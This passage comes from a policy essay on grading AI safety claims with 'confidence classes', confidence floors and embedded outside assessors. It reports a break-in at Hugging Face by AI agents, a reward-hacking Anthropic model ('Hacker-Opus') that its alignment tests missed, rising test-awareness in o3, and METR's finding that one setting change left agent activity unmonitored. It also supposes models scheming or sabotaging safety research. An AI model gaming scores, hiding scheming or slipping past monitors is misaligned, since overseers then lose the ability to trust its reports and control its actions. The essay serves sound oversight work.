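However, the calculation assumes that the safeguards and both barriers fail independently, which is a serious weakness. If there were a 1% chance that one flaw defeated all three, the overall chance would be about 1 in 100. To stay within the limit, the board would need to put the chance of a shared flaw below about 0.07%, but the lowest doubt the table allows is 1%. The same problem affects every step the board approved.

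The developer would therefore have to state independence as a condition of its claim, and the board would have to decide openly whether to accept that condition. If the board refused, it could either keep the limit and stop the project or accept a higher risk.

Some shared flaws are easy to look for. In the RobotCorp case, a tool that the coding agent helped write does not count as an independent check on the agent's code, because the tool and the agent might have the same blind spots. Model M's developer would need a similar rule if M had helped build its own monitor.

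### Should the weakest evidence set the class?

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which concerns AI agents that check work against stated requirements, counts a result as "verified" only if every part of it has decisive evidence. If any part rests on something weaker, such as a careful reading of the code, the certificate lists the result as "supported" instead. This prevents a developer from hiding one poor piece of evidence among many good ones.

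The RobotCorp case shows a problem with the strict rule that the weakest evidence sets the class. Of the case's 18 defeaters, 11 concern the argument, borrowed from Google DeepMind, that the model is unable to scheme. The case relies more on code checks and on physical limits built into the robots, and the team expects to delete the borrowed argument. Under the strict rule, the company could raise its class by deleting that argument, without making anyone safer.

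A better rule would base a claim's class only on the evidence the claim needs. Reviewers could set aside each piece of evidence in turn and check whether the rest still supported the claim at the same class. If it did, that piece would not limit the class. The developer should still have to disclose it, since weak support sometimes turns out to be evidence against the claim.

Reviewers would also have to check that the evidence is of the right kind for the claim. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) discusses AI systems that predict how a patient's condition will change. Accurate forecasts on new patients can support a claim about forecasting, but they don't show which of two treatments would work better, because that requires evidence about cause and effect. Similarly, if M refused every harmful request in a million tests, that would not justify a higher confidence class for the claim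 that M won't sabotage its developer's research.

Even a rule limited to necessary evidence can give a claim too high a class. Suppose a claim is true only if five independent parts are all true, and each part has the 10% doubt of Class C. The chance that all five are true is about 59%, so the claim has about 41% doubt, which is too much even for Class D. A claim's class should be no higher than that of its weakest necessary part, and reviewers should lower it further if the combined doubt is too large.

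A developer whose claim doesn't meet the requirements for a class can also narrow the claim. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats the strength of a claim and the range of conditions it covers as separate, and an author can adjust either. When Model M's developer kept the old tools for its customers, its claim covered fewer conditions and so stayed in Class C.

### Why severe hazards need a floor as well as a cap

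The classes limit what the developer may say about M's safeguards. The board's limit of 1 in 1,000 has a different effect. It works as a confidence floor, and the height of the floor depends on the barriers:

| Chance that the barriers fail | Highest acceptable chance that safeguards fail, with doubt | Minimum confidence in the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | No limit | None |
| 1 in 400 | 40% | 60% |
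| 1 in 200 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 in 20 | 2% | 98% |

These illustrative figures apply to a hazard as serious as a regional blackout. If M could cause something ten times worse and the board wanted a limit of 1 in 10,000, the minimum confidence with barriers that fail 1 time in 200 would rise from 80% to 98%. If the worst M could do was write bad advertising copy, the board would not need a minimum.

Kaur derives a similar rule from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is dangerous, and thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be ten times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. The evidence must then shift the odds tenfold, which takes about 4,600 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad, the regulator would require about 9,200 clean prompts for the same model.

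OpenAI has used something like a floor, though not a numerical one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development, not just at release, when a model reaches the "critical" level.

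Without a floor, a cap could allow a dangerous step early in development. In Class E, the cap forbids the developer from giving a number. If the table had no limits on action and the board had no limit on risk, the developer could still run the large training test that M's board refused, starting thousands of copies behind one weak barrier, without breaking any rule. It might even prefer to stay in Class E, since better tests could produce a figure that someone would hold against it.

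The break-in at Hugging Face happened at this stage of development, during the internal evaluations that OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes. OpenAI did not have to claim publicly that the models were safe before running those tests, so a cap on claimed confidence would not have stopped the tests.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* argues that authors should calibrate the claims they imply as well as those they write down. A developer that starts a large test implies its barriers are good enough for that test. A floor would require the developer to defend that claim before starting.

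## Would confidence classes make decisions safer?

Most people who decide what to do with an AI model did not gather the evidence about it. A board member who approves a test, or an official who reads a company's risk report, usually sees a conclusion and little of the work behind it. A confidence class would show them the state of the evidence alongside the conclusion, in a form they could read in seconds.

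When OpenAI's leaders decided whether to resume tests before the Hugging Face break-in, they did not know about earlier warning signs. Suppose the company had assigned a confidence class to the claim that its agents could not contact one another, and had a rule to withdraw that class if any agents made contact. The leaders would then have had to approve the tests with that claim marked as unsupported. They might still have gone ahead, and the rule would have failed if nobody had recorded the contact.

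Classes could also make developers' claims easier to compare. Anthropic rates one risk "low", and Google DeepMind has argued that a model "could not cause severe harm". A regulator can't tell from these words which company has better evidence. Under the illustrative class table, DeepMind's claim could be no higher than Class D, because no separate team had repeated the tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation GovAI, suggests that a standard rating system could help readers compare developers, though the assessments would need to cover similar ground by similar methods.

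A class that lapses would also make it harder to quote an early result as though it were a late one. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 model, whose rate of mentioning that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one period of training. Anyone who relied on tests from the start of that period would have trusted the finished model's good behaviour too much.

These benefits are plausible, but cost engineering offers only indirect support for them. The data from RAND and Hollmann show how far estimates missed actual costs but don't compare companies that use classes with companies that don't. Estimators also misquote AACE's ranges, so class labels can spread the false precision they were meant to prevent.

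### No record of severe outcomes

Cost engineers can check their estimated ranges against what finished plants actually cost. Severe AI incidents are too rare for developers to check their risk estimates this way. If 30 frontier models were in use at any time, each with a claimed yearly risk below 1 in 1,000, supporting that claim at 95% confidence would take a century without an incident, and the models in use by then would have little in common with the first ones.

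Developers could instead check smaller claims that prove true or false within months. A safety case contains many of these, such as "our monitors cover all agents that staff use" or "nobody will get past this filter in the next 90 days". METR tested a claim like the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. Changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so that activity went unmonitored. METR also found a bug that left some agents' helpers unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within a day. If Anthropic had assigned a confidence class to a claim of complete coverage, either discovery would have counted as a failed claim in that class.

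Suppose developers make 100 independent claims in Class B, which allows for 5% doubt. About five should be false. If the 5% figure were right, ten or more would be false in only about 3% of such groups, so ten false claims would be good evidence that the true error rate for Class B is higher than 5%.

Some of the data needed to work out how often safety claims fail already exists. In September OpenAI published six reports on worrying model behaviour from the previous six months. To calculate a failure rate, developers would also have to record their claims in advance and count how many held.

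Even a good record on small claims would not prove a claim about blackouts, because a catastrophe might have causes that everyday faults do not share. Developers could be shown to be overconfident if their record was poor, but a good record could not confirm a risk of 1 in 1,000. For severe harm, the percentages in a class table would still be policy choices, much like the British limit on reliability claims for nuclear software.

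### A stamp of approval

Alek Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, rejects a popular plan for slowing AI development, in which a company must either convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy or halt development. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Westover expects them to let dangerous models through, so that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

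A class table could make this worse. "Class B" fits in a press release, and few readers would ask what it left out.

The best reply is that a safety case built on immature methods should receive a low confidence class, and a confidence floor would then block the dangerous step. Fixed requirements would also leave auditors less to decide under pressure. An outsider can check whether a separate team repeated the tests, or whether the developer has left a known defeater unanswered. Publishing the requirements would make favouritism, which Westover lists as a smaller concern, easier to notice.

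Someone would still have to judge whether a defeater had been answered well enough, and a company in a hurry would focus its efforts on influencing that judgement. The reply therefore works only if the person making the judgement can reject an answer without suffering for it.

Westover also argues that even if a magic box could perfectly identify which deployments would cause direct harm, blocking only those would be a mistake. Thieves could still steal a dangerous model that nobody had deployed, or the methods for building one. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Rivals and other governments would also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later. And if releases and demanding tests can trigger a halt, companies may avoid both, leaving the public less aware of what AI can do.

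Confidence classes can partly answer this objection because they apply to tests and training as well as deployment. The claim that no foreign state could steal Model M's weights, for example, could have its own class. But a class reflects the evidence on a given day, and a board can't use it to estimate how long a gap will take to close. The developer could therefore discover in the same week that M is dangerous and that its security needs another year of work.

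### Too little time for a strong case

According to an older argument, companies are unlikely to produce strong safety cases for very capable AI if progress stays fast. The first reason given is that a company would have to protect its models from the most capable state hackers, which could take years and slow its research badly. Westover believes states could already steal AI companies' methods.

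The company would also have to deal with scheming. In the earlier example, even a very long clean record left a 6% chance that Model M was unsafe but could tell when it was being tested. To bring the yearly risk below 1 in 1,000 in the worst case, separate barriers would have to stop more than 98% of M's attempts to cause harm. Showing that the barriers could do this would get harder as M became more capable.

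Earlier AI systems might speed up the work. If they made safety research ten times faster for a year, the company would get ten years of work done in one. But it would first need good reason to believe that those systems were not sabotaging the research.

A company without a strong safety case could stop, but if it stopped for several years it would probably lose its place at the frontier. Its leaders might also sincerely believe that they were more careful than their rivals, and conclude that the world would be safer if they continued.

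A defender of confidence classes can accept nearly all of this, because the classes don't assume that developers can make strong cases. Using them would make it public when developers could not, so a government would at least know if every frontier developer remained in Class D. A developer that could not support a claim that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000 might be able to support a claim that it is below 1 in 20, and officials could then decide whether the public should accept that risk.

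It is harder to tell whether that knowledge would change anything. The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that evidence of danger can affect a company's schedule, but they are far shorter than the pauses described as unlikely in the older argument.

### Documents in place of knowledge

A developer that needs a certain class has a reason to produce whatever the table lists. If Class C requires a separate team to repeat the tests, the developer could divide one team in two and give both halves the same test scripts. It could reach the required number of tests by rewording old ones, or answer each defeater with a paragraph that nobody checks. Honest staff can do something similar. A manager who has to get Model M into Class C by March will look for evidence that fills the gaps in the file. The manager may also stop looking for reasons to think M is dangerous, which is much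 how the Nimrod safety case went wrong.

Outside reviews do not automatically prevent this. Charnock and colleagues warn that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to curate documents and influence how staff behave. If developers schedule the reviews themselves, they may invite reviewers when they expect good results.

Checking test records at random would help reviewers find weak evidence. Suppose Model M's developer submits 200 test records, and 20 describe tests too weak to show anything. A reviewer who examines ten records at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one weak one. Examining 30 raises the chance to about 97%. International nuclear inspectors and food and drug regulators also make unannounced visits, though a surprise visit to an AI company could disrupt costly training runs.

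Reviewers could also check a developer's tests by running them on a model with a known problem. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus, which pursued high scores instead of its assigned task. It was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, yet Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment. If tests had to detect such a model before they could support a high confidence class, these would not have qualified, however many Anthropic had run. Reviewers would need to keep some problem models secret, because a developer could tune its tests to a model it had already seen.

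### Three alternatives

People who prefer to judge confidence case by case argue, as Littlewood and Strigini did, that systems differ too much for uniform limits. An expert reviewer can give credit for a new kind of evidence that no table covers. But readers then have to trust the reviewer's standard, which may change from one case to the next.

Others tie safeguards to the hazard, using capability thresholds. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that neither model had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and kept its existing GPT-5.6 safeguards. It tested the models at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper limit on their abilities. Capability thresholds can protect people before anyone has settled how confident to be in a safety case, but they fail if the developer underestimates the model, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

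Limits on the pace of development don't require a safety case. As a stopgap, Westover suggests that the United States could ban companies from using any model for AI research until six months after they made it. It could also ban AI research with any model made after January 2026, or cut computing for AI research to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero. Westover considers the Hugging Face break-in and recent security failures sufficient evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe, and thinks the United States has a lead of several months over China that it could use to slow down.

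Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also argues for slowing down, but without halting training. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn this from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

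Suppose Model M has just finished training and its developer's staff want to use it for AI research. Each approach would base the decision on something different:

| Approach | What the decision depends on | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence classes | The class of the claim that M will not sabotage the research, and the strength of the barriers around M | Someone gives the claim too high a class |
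| Case-by-case judgement | Reviewers' opinion of the whole argument | Reviewers accept a weak argument, and outsiders can't tell |
| Safeguards tied to hazard | Whether M has crossed a capability threshold | The developer underestimates M |
| Six-month wait | The date on which the developer made M | M is still unsafe when the wait ends |

An outsider can check a date much more easily than an argument, and this is a large advantage while methods are immature. But when the wait ends, the developer still has to decide whether M is safe to use. Westover wants researchers to develop a proper science of risk assessment while other measures slow AI down. Developers could try out confidence classes during that time, and the pace limit would protect people if the classes turned out to be wrong. But a pace limit might not last, and Westover acknowledges that pausing too long could let an adversary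 build powerful AI first.

### Who should assign the class?

Model M's developer knows the most about M and has the most to gain from a high confidence class. A government could enforce its decisions, but it would need experts and access to the company. Embedded assessors, who work for an outside organisation but review systems inside the company, might have the knowledge without the same interest in the result. Other industries have used similar arrangements for years. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and a federal banking regulator keeps staff at the largest banks.

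In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such assessors the same kind of ongoing access as an employee, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. More than 100 people then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want assessors to have full editorial control, protection from retaliation and the same access as senior staff who do comparable work. They also say a company should not own its assessors, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find.

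In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four organisations. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, while Goodfire is to study the internal workings of OpenAI's models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in detail, and they fall well short of what Charnock and colleagues recommend:

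| Question | Recommendation of Charnock and colleagues | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors see? | Whatever comparable senior staff can see, unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks |
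| What can they publish? | Detailed reports at least every three months | A report on released models only |
| What can the developer remove? | Sensitive information, under narrow rules | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior safety employee, then the board and, in exceptional cases, a government body | OpenAI executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which also receives the full findings |

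Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who make the same complaint and had expected the access Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees with the complaint but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

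The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious problem for a class scheme. If Model M were deployed only internally, its assessors could report a low class to the board, but the public would hear nothing until M's release. A developer could solve this by agreeing to let assessors always publish the class, since a single letter reveals almost nothing useful to a rival or attacker. But publishing the letter without the reasons for it could mislead people. Charnock and colleagues warn that merely announcing a review can create a false sense of security.

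Assessors also need access during training. According to Charnock and colleagues, signs of scheming can increase partway through training and then disappear, perhaps because the model has learned to phrase its reasoning innocently. The finished model may therefore look safer than an earlier version without being safer. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in.

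Apollo's own pilot would fit a class scheme well. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for undermining the people or systems that control them.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
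- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The team could give each claim its own class, so that strong evidence for the third claim would not hide weak evidence for the fourth. This matters because the third claim would mean little without the fourth.

But under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined, and explain how this limits its conclusions. With confidence classes, Apollo could treat the refusal as an open defeater and lower the class.

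Engineers must also feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had co-led its safety-case programme. In their letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts as they used to. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, but if they are right, better access to documents would not make up for the loss of open discussion.

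Assessors have interests of their own. According to a news report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. Such an arrangement may be useful to OpenAI, but it is a poor basis for assigning confidence classes. Even assessors with no such ties may grow sympathetic to the people they work beside every day. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors, making them wait before joining the developer or a rival, and having colleagues outside the company review their findings.

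These safeguards suggest a division of work in which the developer would propose a class and supply the evidence. The assessors could accept or lower the class but not raise it, and colleagues from outside the company would check their decision. The principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) include giving the developer time to fix a problem before publication. In that case, the assessors would publish the classes from before and after the repair. Otherwise the record would contain only repaired claims, and nobody could use it to find out how often a class was wrong.

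The assessors would also need some power over the developer's decisions. Transluce can take its concerns to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but its published terms give it no authority to stop a test or a release. Under the same terms, Model M's assessors could lower a claim to Class E and tell the board why, but the developer could still start the large training test immediately.
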